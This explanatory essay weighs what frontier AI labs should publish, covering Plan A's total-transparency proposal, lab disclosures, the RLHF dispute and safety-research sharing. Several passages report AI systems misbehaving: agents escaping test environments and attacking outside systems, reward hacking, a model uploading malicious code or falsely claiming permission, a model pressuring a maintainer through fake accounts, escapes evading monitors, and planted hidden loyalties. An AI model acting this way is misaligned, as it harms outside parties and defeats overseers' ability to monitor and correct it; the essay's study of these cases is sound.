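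The disagreement is partly about which outsiders use the research. Finding A, the training method that halves the computing power a model needs, would be of limited use to most university departments, which couldn't afford a frontier training run even at half the price. Rival labs could use it at once. More outsiders can use material that helps them examine a model. The Allen Institute for AI's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that open weights let people use and adapt a model, and that the institute's own fully open releases go further. A lab that wants many people to look for problems gets more help from releasing training data than from releasing an efficiency method, and does less to speed up its rivals.

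Capabilities research can also contain important facts about safety. Suppose a lab finds a way to save computing power by letting a model do more of its reasoning in an internal form that people can't read. If the lab keeps this result as a trade secret, it withholds the safety information too.

### Hidden aims and concentrated power

A company could use the examples and rewards in training to give a model an aim that the company never mentions, such as steering a government customer towards decisions that suit the company. To hide this, the company only has to keep that part of the training private. Testing the finished model may not expose the aim if the model acts on it only in rare situations. Someone who can read the training code and the rules for rewards has a better chance of finding it, and can look again if the model later does something suspicious.

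The METR staff member who writes on Planned Obsolescence calls such hidden aims "secret loyalties" and is especially concerned about them in systems that governments and armed forces may come to depend on. Secrecy protects a government's hidden aims as well as a company's, since officials could ask a lab to build them in on grounds of national security.

Even an AI without hidden aims could give a few people too much power. Kokotajlo argues that the small group in charge of the first AGI would be able to use it to take over the US government. He also expects lesser temptations. For example, the group might fear that they would be tried for earlier reckless decisions if they shared power, and ask their AI how to avoid a trial. He once thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. Now he thinks good people would be tempted too, so the rest of society needs to know what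 they are doing.

A reader replied under his essay that knowledge would not be enough. The reader argued that whoever decides the AI's goals will hold the power, and that no existing procedure lets humanity as a whole take part in that decision. If a lab announced its success and tried to invent such a procedure, the reader expected the government to take control. This is a fair criticism of openness as a complete solution. Earlier knowledge would still give legislatures, courts and the press time to act, which they wouldn't have if they learned of a development nine months late, though they might not use that time.

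### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project takes these arguments furthest by proposing total research transparency, which would make nearly all frontier research public at once. The proposal is part of Plan A, a scenario running to 2040 that the forecasters recommend rather than predict.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains its proposed US-China agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The forecasters estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. All of these chips would go into data centres that both countries inspect. Companies would keep training better models there,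 below a capability limit that the two governments would raise together.

Technology companies would still own and run the data centres. Several companies would share a campus, and American and Chinese auditors with monitoring equipment would make sure that each kept complete logs. Some data centres would only run finished, approved models for customers. The others would do research and training, and would sort their information into three databases:

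- An opaque internal database would hold model weights, some datasets, some training settings and the model's internal activity. No person could look inside it, including the company's own staff.
- A transparent internal database would hold the rest, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning.
- A public database would record everything that went into or out of the research data centre.

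Anyone could request material from the transparent database, and anything released would go on the public internet. They could also have an AI search the records and write a report. Outsiders could buy computing time inside the data centre and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

Each research data centre could send out at most about one megabyte per second, and people would bid for a share of it. The cap helps protect the weights but isn't enough by itself. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a thief using the whole connection could send out in about 23 days. Alexander writes that stealing weights over the network would take decades, but for a model this size that is true only if the thief can use less than about 0.3% of the connection. The forecasters also rely on everyone being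 able to see what goes out.

They compare total transparency with three alternatives.

| Option | What leaves the research data centres | What the public can judge | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights, much of the training data and a few other items | Safety cases in full | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Weights for customer services, reports that both governments approve, and the researchers themselves | Whatever the approved reports contain | About 47% |
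| Algorithmic security | Weights for customer services only; researchers and auditors stay inside | Almost nothing, so it has to trust the auditors | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | No new safety cases | No new methods to leak |

The forecasters call these percentages very rough and note that they are not security experts. Even total transparency would not leak all progress, because some of it comes from better datasets, which would stay private. The estimates also don't account for when a method leaks, and one that leaks after two years is far less useful to a rival than one that leaks the same day.

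Based on these rough numbers, filtered transparency looks like a poor choice. A covert project would still get about 70% as much as under total transparency, because researchers can remember algorithms and take them elsewhere, while the public would lose sight of most of the research. Algorithmic security does far more to stop leaks, but only by confining researchers and cutting off nearly all outside oversight. Someone mainly worried about covert projects should therefore probably choose algorithmic security or a halt, and someone mainly worried about bad decisions should choose total transparency.

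The forecasters are more worried about bad decisions. Regulators would have to decide which new training methods are too dangerous, but today most experts on the latest methods work for the companies being regulated. Showing the evidence to rival companies would help, since each has an incentive to report a competitor's recklessness. But all the companies would still be biased against industry-wide rules. If the evidence were public, anyone could point out a regulator's mistake, and a court could judge whether a company's complaint of unfair treatment was justified.

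Total transparency would make hidden aims much harder to plant, but it would not rule them out. A company that wanted to plant a secret loyalty would try to do it through the training data that outsiders can't read. Outsiders could see from the logs that the company had used a locked dataset, and they could experiment on the model before and after it was trained on that data, but they couldn't read the examples.

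### What a questionnaire misses

One alternative is for labs to answer evaluators' questions. The METR staff member tried this in a process of several months that led to a public report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A July 2026 essay, *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes what went wrong.

METR had to decide what its argument about risk would be before it saw the evidence, and then write questions to fill in that argument. Each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. METR could therefore ask whether a model reasoned in "neuralese", an internal form that people can't read, and all four companies answered that none did. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have suggested problems that nobody had thought of. A friend of the writer compared this to a security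 audit in which the auditor never sees the building's plans and can only ask whether staff know of any unlocked doors.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. Companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a very small group at METR could discuss the material, even internally. During another exercise, in which an evaluator worked inside a lab, only one METR employee knew how it was going, and he kept it from his manager for three weeks. When the staff could finally talk to more experts, they heard a range of points that METR had missed.

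This is one participant's account, but the writer has reasons to defend the questionnaire. METR's business is outside evaluation, and the writer expects that society will have to settle for a version of it, with more evaluators placed inside labs. The writer still concludes that anything less than total transparency makes it harder to know whether people can trust these systems, and adds that any agreement about what a lab must disclose is weakened by the need for somebody to write the list in advance.

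### What it would cost

The most serious objection to publishing everything concerns models that people have already downloaded. Plan A would ban new advanced open-weight models, but nobody can recall the old ones, and some new methods might make them dangerous. Finding A saves computing power when a lab trains a new model from the start, so it does little for existing weights. A better way to train a finished model further could make old models more capable. DeepSeek made its R1 reasoning model by further training V3, whose weights it had released a few weeks earlier. Anyone with enough chips could repeat that step on old weights with whatever technique the labs publish next.

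Total transparency, unlike secrecy, is also hard to reverse, because a government can't take back methods it has published. The forecasters answer that their agreement would limit the discovery of new algorithms, so progress would come mainly from more chips. They also calculate that a covert project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Both answers depend on the agreement lasting. Alexander thinks it would probably fall apart if the two countries did nothing with it for fifty years, so he wants them to finish what they need it for within a decade or two.

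Séb Krier, a policy specialist who used to work for the UK government, objected that forced publication would weaken property rights and commercial incentives. The forecasters conceded in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the policy would "dramatically cut AI company profits", but argued that it would give more companies and countries frontier AI and let everyone see the code behind systems that run the economy.

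Krier added that the public should care less about algorithms now, because they have mattered less compared with chips since about 2018. If he is right, companies also have less to lose by publishing them, which is hard to reconcile with his view that algorithms are too valuable to take from companies.

His objection about the state is stronger. He argues that Plan A moves concentrated power from companies to governments, and that its inspections can detect a country cheating but not a government abusing its access. The forecasters reply that a US president can already see into data centres and take over companies, and that publication would give everyone else the same view. That answers the complaint about research, but the agreement also lets governments monitor how people use AI, as another critic pointed out in the essay *AI 2040*. Under the plan, services that keep no record of what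 users ask would be limited worldwide to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The forecasters say the plan would still work with far more private use, so this limit may not be essential.

The same critic favours open, reproducible AI science but still doubts the deal, because it has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company's published records show that it is working on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the work and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten each other until they agree. Publication would let each government see what the other is doing, but it wouldn't settle how they should respond. The forecasters replied that even a loose arrangement is better than what exists now, and invited better ideas.

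The United States would also give up part of its lead over China, which the critic put at about eight months. The METR writer calls that lead a huge chunk of the country's geopolitical advantage, although part of it comes from having more chips. Alexander thinks China would sign because it is losing and a guaranteed tie would suit it. By the same reasoning, the leader has the least reason to sign. The forecasters accept that if China caught up, Washington would want the deal more and Beijing less. A deal would therefore require both governments to fear losing control of AI enough to sign despite these opposing incentives.

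Finally, openness might discourage the research that the public most needs. A lab that must publish every result may avoid tests that could embarrass it, such as a search for cases in which its model lies. The forecasters call this safety theatre and list it as a disadvantage compared with filtered transparency, under which only auditors and other companies would see a bad result. Their design partly remedies this by letting anyone buy computing time and test the model, so a lab can't keep a problem hidden by declining to look for it. That works only if some outsider has the money and thinks of the test.

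### Saying how capable a system is, but not how it was made

Most of Kokotajlo's policy requests are much more modest than Plan A. Once a lab's models reached a set score, it would post its best internal results on every important ability, including results from unreleased models. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. It would publish its safety case, invite comments, and let employees criticise it without prior approval. A lab could do all this without describing its training methods.

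Two releases by OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 came close to this kind of disclosure. The company published OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September to show how AI was speeding up its own research. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It gave these measurements from its research staff:

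- By mid-August the median researcher used agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) worth more than $600 a day at the prices customers pay. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.
- Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June their total was lower than the human one.
- From January to July, agents succeeded more often at tasks of several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

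An outsider can work out from these numbers that roughly one agent was running around the clock for each employee at work, since an average of 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours. This measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved, so a slow agent counts for as much as a fast one. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as these measures, because the tasks that AI can't do will hold it back.

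The most revealing passage is about computing power. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, which might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI said the rise made up for about 85% of the fall. Any reader, including a competitor, can work out from these figures that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in question, a share OpenAI doesn't state. The public also learned that restricting one model moved most of the freed chips to other models and left the total almost unchanged.

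Nobody outside OpenAI can check the measurements in its report. An AI classifier decided whether an agent had succeeded, OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and outsiders have no sample of the tasks to grade. They also can't tell whether researchers ran more experiments because of the agents or because OpenAI had more computing power, which it said had grown a great deal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence was insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research, and that well-designed transparency could help. OpenAI's report provides the kind of indicators CSET wanted, but OpenAI chose them and said that it would balance future disclosures against "security and proprietary information".

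The second disclosure came in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It described the company's progress on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On the weekend of the September report, Pachocki had called for the industry to slow down, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). He now wanted labs to agree on a perplexity limit that none would pass until they had better ways to monitor their models.

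OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. The model behind the original ChatGPT scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 47% across these models. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which ones. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that labs usually keep such numbers as trade secrets.

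One other company, Microsoft, has been able to run the same test. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The comparison is fair because both companies use the same tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces. Microsoft's AI chief called its access to the text a special case. The text comes from OpenAI's internal code, so other outsiders can't repeat the test. Microsoft's result also doesn't show whether OpenAI measured its own models correctly. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, wondered whether the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI measured it.

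A bigger problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. As Pachocki acknowledged, teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable but doesn't improve its perplexity score. thezvi notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A government that watched only this score would have seen little change while the models went from answering questions to doing hours of programming. Google DeepMind researchers also pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

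The curve falls steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. The two companies may differ, or OpenAI and METR may be counting different things. Governments would like to know which, since the answer affects how soon AI research might start to accelerate itself. They can't learn this from a published score, because explaining why the curve fell requires explaining what the researchers did.

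OpenAI's decision also put pressure on others. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, argued that if OpenAI could publish its scores, they can't be very sensitive, and that Anthropic should release its own. That doesn't quite follow, because OpenAI said it was accepting a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic may also have a legal reason to wait. According to thezvi, it is in a quiet period until 14 December following its share offering, and securities law makes new disclosures risky during that time.

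A lab could treat finding A the same way, announcing that it now needs half the computing power to train a model without explaining how. Governments could use that number because some rules count the operations used in training. China's draft export rule, for example, applies at 10^26. A model trained with finding A on 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below that threshold but be as capable as one trained on 10^26 by the old method. Rivals would learn only that a twofold saving is possible. Nobody outside the lab could confirm the figure without the method, but an evaluator inside could repeat the paired training runs and report whether the saving was real.

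## Sharing findings about safety

Labs usually have less of a lead to protect in safety research than in a training method like finding A. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they favour sharing it, even as they publish less of their other work. Labs still withhold some safety research, sometimes for good reasons.

### Why defenders of secrecy make an exception

When a lab hides a safety method, its rivals' models stay more dangerous than they need to be, and people with no connection to any lab may get hurt. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped OpenAI's closed test environment. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited the incident in his September call for a slowdown.

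Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each have a 2% chance per year of an accident that harms everyone, so the expected number of accidents is 0.1 a year. One lab then finds a method that halves the risk. If only that lab uses the method, the expected number falls to 0.09, and if all five use it, to 0.05. Sharing the method can therefore prevent five times as many expected accidents as keeping it private, and the other labs don't have to search for it themselves.

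In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If every team gets a method that halves the slowdown from each precaution, the leader's safety level doubles. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 75% to 50%. It falls just as far if the leader keeps the method to itself, because in the model only the winner can cause a disaster.

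The case for sharing safety findings assumes that labs behind the leader can also do serious harm, or that nobody knows who will lead. Both seem true. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all attacked real targets during tests set up by the same outside firm, Irregular. ITPro also reports that Anthropic strengthened its test environments partly because of evidence OpenAI had shared.

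Some arguments favor keeping safety findings private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a LessWrong essay that itself supports sharing, notes that hoarding forces every lab to build its own safety team, which may then understand its methods better and have less time for capabilities work. Small public failures can also create pressure for regulation, as when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. These arguments have merit, but relying on them means hoping that the failures stay small.

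### Why labs withhold safety work anyway

The same essay collects conflicting accounts from people who have worked at the labs. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished and that it should do more to release it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing a large staff who worked mainly on practical harms such as hate speech, self-harm and political manipulation, while Gao was describing the smaller body of work on existential risk.

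Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when his research drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If so, it would be harder to publish finding B, the evidence that a common training step makes models hide their reasoning, because the lab has no remedy to announce with it. A lead researcher at Anthropic said that people there were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

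The essay's writer thinks most unpublished safety work has a dull explanation. A paper takes weeks to write, the next model is due, and much of the work is engineering that nobody would call a discovery. But the writer also suspects commercial motives. A lab might want to be the only one that can meet a future safety law. Or it might have found a safeguard that works but costs too much to run, and publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab doesn't use it.

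A reader of the essay made the good objection that a lab gains little by keeping secret the research that matters most for preventing catastrophes. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't make things up or delete their files, but few will pay extra for a slightly lower risk of human extinction, since that risk falls on everyone whichever company they choose. The writer replied that this research is hard to separate from research that makes models more attractive to customers. For example, a model that takes computing power without permission worries safety researchers and also runs up the customer's bill.

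The self-driving car industry gives a hint of what happens when safety helps companies sell their product. For an April 2025 study, which the essay describes, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry and found that they treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, which made companies reluctant to share crash data. These companies have to show that their vehicles are safe before they can sell rides, so whoever solves a safety problem first gets to market first. If AI laws become as strict, labs may have more reason to withhold safety research than they do now, unless the laws also require them to share it.

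A simpler motive for withholding findings is to avoid embarrassment. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests, many news stories vilified Claude. One of the essay's readers thought the press was punishing the only lab that published such results. Former Google DeepMind researchers have told the Financial Times that the company grew wary of papers that made Gemini look worse than its rivals.

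A lab should sometimes withhold a safety result. Publishing a working way around the safeguards of a model already on sale immediately helps attackers. An early result that people are likely to misread can use up public attention needed for a later, firmer warning. The researcher Alex Turner has also suggested that models may learn to misbehave from training text about misbehaving models, a problem he calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". He would rather labs filter such text out of their training data than have people stop writing about the problem.

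### The dispute over human feedback

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise models on tasks that people can't check unaided, for example by having a second model point out mistakes in the first one's code to a human judge. A lab that can tell good work from bad on harder tasks can also train its models to do those tasks. One reader of the LessWrong essay thought much of the labs' safety research was of this kind, and that labs probably would not want to publish it by default.

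People have argued longest about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the lab trains the first model to give answers the second rates highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version, which they hoped would help make AI do what people want even when nobody can write the goal down. They used about 900 human judgements to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

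The technique also made products much better. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach.

Christiano defended the research in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that having people judge a model's behaviour and training on their judgements is the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and that researchers can't do much about its harder problems until the basic version works. He thought the research had done little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well and other people would have developed the technique anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that holding it back might have led people to underestimate their models,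 and to a more sudden jump once they found out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed about the effect on the pace. He thought the technique had removed one of the main obstacles to selling language models, and that ChatGPT's success then drew far more money and attention to AI. Other critics doubted that the technique did much for safety. In a 2023 survey of more than 250 papers, Casper and colleagues pointed out that human judges make mistakes, that models can mislead them, and that people are bad at judging hard tasks, which matter most as models improve.

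Later evidence supports parts of both positions. In 2023 Meta researchers and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. In 65% of comparisons, people rated its answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. This fits Christiano's claim about imitation. Since then, the largest gains from reinforcement learning have come in reasoning models such as o1 and R1, and much of their training relied on answers that a program can check rather than on anyone's preferences.

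On the other hand, investment in AI did surge after ChatGPT, as Habryka said. In April 2025, OpenAI also withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and blamed the flattery partly on a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on human feedback teaches models to please people, which doesn't always serve them well.

The size of the paper's effect on the pace of AI will stay in dispute, because nobody can rerun the years since 2017 without it. Whether it should have been published is a narrower question. If a lab can get most of the way to a usable chatbot through imitation, secrecy would probably have delayed such chatbots by months, and it would have kept outsiders from finding the method's flaws. In hindsight, publishing looks like the right decision, even for someone who wishes chatbots had come later.

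A lab can sort safety findings by whether a rival that cared nothing about safety would want them. Such a rival would have no use for a test that catches a model lying, but it would want better oversight of hard tasks, so the lab has to weigh how publishing an oversight result would affect the race, much as it would for finding A.

### What the companies' safety papers cover

The staff accounts and a count of papers both suggest that the unpublished work is about practical harms. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The researchers classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability, with help from an OpenAI model.

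Safety was the subject of 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. But the companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance and misinformation, appeared in the titles or abstracts of only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

The table gives some of those counts. The team divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their number of authors, which yields 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. The percentages are out of those totals.

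| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and cheating on rewards | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about misinformation a third as often as universities did, but about invented facts and coding errors twice as often. Reducing errors makes a product better, while a paper on how the product spreads falsehoods can be quoted in a lawsuit against the company. Strauss and colleagues give a similar commercial explanation, though they also blame a preoccupation with existential risk.

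The study counts what companies published, so it can't show whether they did the missing research and kept it private or never did it. French-Owen's account suggests that some of this research exists, at least at OpenAI. The study also leaves out system cards, which labs release with new models and which often report tests for persuasion and other harms. Universities did no better on persuasion and flattery, and the study found no papers from companies or universities on addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them.

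University researchers are at a disadvantage because the companies hold the records of conversations between users and models. Strauss and colleagues suggest a system like the one that requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits when they do. Companies would give approved researchers samples of the records, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest.

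### Working through finding B

Finding B is a safety result that a lab might be tempted to keep to itself. Suppose that in the lab's paired test, the copy trained without the step mentioned the planted hint in 60 of every 100 cases where it used the hint, and the copy trained with the step mentioned it in 15. A monitor that reads only the working would then miss 85% of such cases with the second copy, compared with 40% with the first.

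Other labs that use the step gain most from learning this, since they may be relying on a monitor that has mostly stopped working. Businesses that run the lab's models with a monitor also gain, as do evaluators who accept readable reasoning as evidence that a model is safe. Attackers gain little. A company that wanted to plant a hidden aim in its own model could use the step to make the aim harder to spot, but it would probably discover the effect by trying the step.

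The cost to the lab depends on how much it releases.

| What the lab releases | What others can do | What rivals learn about its recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement alone | Grow more cautious about readable reasoning | Almost nothing |
| The planted-hint test | Check their own models before and after each training step | Almost nothing |
| The name of the step | Test that step first | That this lab uses it |
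| A repeat of the experiment on an open model | Reproduce the effect and look for a remedy | That the step matters, but not the lab's own settings |
| The lab's own training settings | Repeat the original experiment exactly | Part of the recipe |

The lab could release everything except its own settings. The step is common, so rivals would learn very little from its name, and the repeat on an open model would let anyone check the result. The repeat might fail, because an effect in a large model doesn't always appear in a small one. In that case, the lab should still publish the test and name the step. It should also withhold some test questions so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

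The lab should first confirm the result. With 100 uses of the hint per copy, a gap of 60 to 15 is far too wide to come from luck in the choice of questions. But two training runs with the same settings can also turn out differently, and asking more questions won't reveal that. The lab needs several pairs of runs, on smaller models if the full size costs too much. After that, it has little reason to delay publishing. It should delay publishing finding C because defenders need time to replace the broken cryptography, but nobody is waiting to exploit finding B.

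In March 2025, OpenAI reported that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI advised other developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, and it could do so without revealing how it trained its products. That July, 41 researchers from the major American labs and safety organisations asked developers to consider how their decisions affect the readability of a model's reasoning (Galetti, 2026, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*). When labs publish jointly, no single lab gets all the bad headlines.

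Anthropic went further in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a 31 August post that describes faults in its own training. *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, gives the details. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that its Claude Mythos Preview model was reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without properly doing it. Anthropic undid three days of training. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month, reviewed them, and found faults such as broken tasks and openings for cheating in more than 10% of the environments in use.

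Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments that allowed or had produced reward hacking. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its test environment, attack outside systems and rewrite its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved comparably. This before-and-after comparison is much like finding B's. It identifies the cause and includes the numbers but not the environments themselves.

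Publishing the finding still gave rivals something useful, which Anthropic accepted. A broken task wastes computing power, so a lab that reads the "more than 10%" figure and checks its own environments will probably end up with a more capable model as well as a safer one. The result doesn't show that reward hacking caused the attacks on real systems that summer, and the company said that misalignment can have other causes.

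### Incident reports and outside testers

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) is Anthropic's fullest account of those attacks. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

The company had found three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to show METR, an outside organization, it discovered that this search had missed a batch, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

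SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic also tested why the models behaved as they did. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Researchers reran the episode in a simulation from various points, and the model judged its surroundings to be real only 1% of the time. Separate copies of the model, which saw the same evidence without the task, labelled 79% of it as real. When the researchers told the model outright that its actions affected the real internet, it never carried out the attack.

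Any lab can use that result immediately by writing accurate instructions for its tests. Such instructions would not have been enough for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was in a real environment 89% of the time but claimed 75% of the time that it had permission. Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause of this biased reasoning but found no definitive one. The company agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, which matters because almost everything in the account comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage.

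The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, lost control of Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests between 25 and 28 July 2026. One of the models used fake accounts to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI published a 35-page technical report within a week of discovering the problem. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* compares it favourably with OpenAI's first report on the Hugging Face attack, which seemed intended as much to advertise the models' hacking skills as to inform the public. AISI had no product to sell, which presumably made candour easier.

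AISI's later work bears directly on finding B. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers what one model can still catch when it monitors another. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

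The Chinese news site ifeng reports the main results. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had been limited to problems that would take about six minutes. AISI also had models try to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

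The newest model that AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, scored 32% on the same measure. AISI did not disclose who made it. A code name lets the public see the trend without waiting for the developer to agree to bad publicity, which suits finding B. The lab could give its planted-hint test to AISI, which would run it on several companies' models and publish the results under code names. But a code name doesn't help a business decide which model to trust. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, also depended on trust from both sides. It drew on 25 interviews with experts, some of them at frontier labs.

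### Sharing among labs, without the public

Labs can also tell each other and nobody else. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the industry funds. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director told Congress in June (Meserole (2026), *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

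- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously

Sharing is voluntary, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is strongest on outside attackers. It is less clear whether it covers finding B, a weakness that comes from a lab's own training and doesn't need an attacker to exploit it. The agreement's reference to "weaknesses" that compromise a model's safety could include it. The LessWrong essay also notes that nothing in the public description commits members to sharing remedies, such as alignment methods.

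Most of what outsiders know about the agreement's use comes from the Forum. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on requests that could serve either research or an attack. The update doesn't give the number of exchanges or an example of a model that a member changed as a result. A reader of the LessWrong essay had asked how many staff the Forum employs, whom they answer to and what its workshops have achieved, because some industry groups do real work and others are only publicity. The essay's writer agreed that recommending the Forum without checking had been too hasty.

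The best-known exchange protected the labs' own commercial interests. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that train their own models on the outputs of American ones, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that relies on a Bloomberg story. Meserole argued that this is also a safety matter, because the copies inherit a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a reasonable argument, but the labs would have had the same commercial reason to cooperate even if the copies had been safe.

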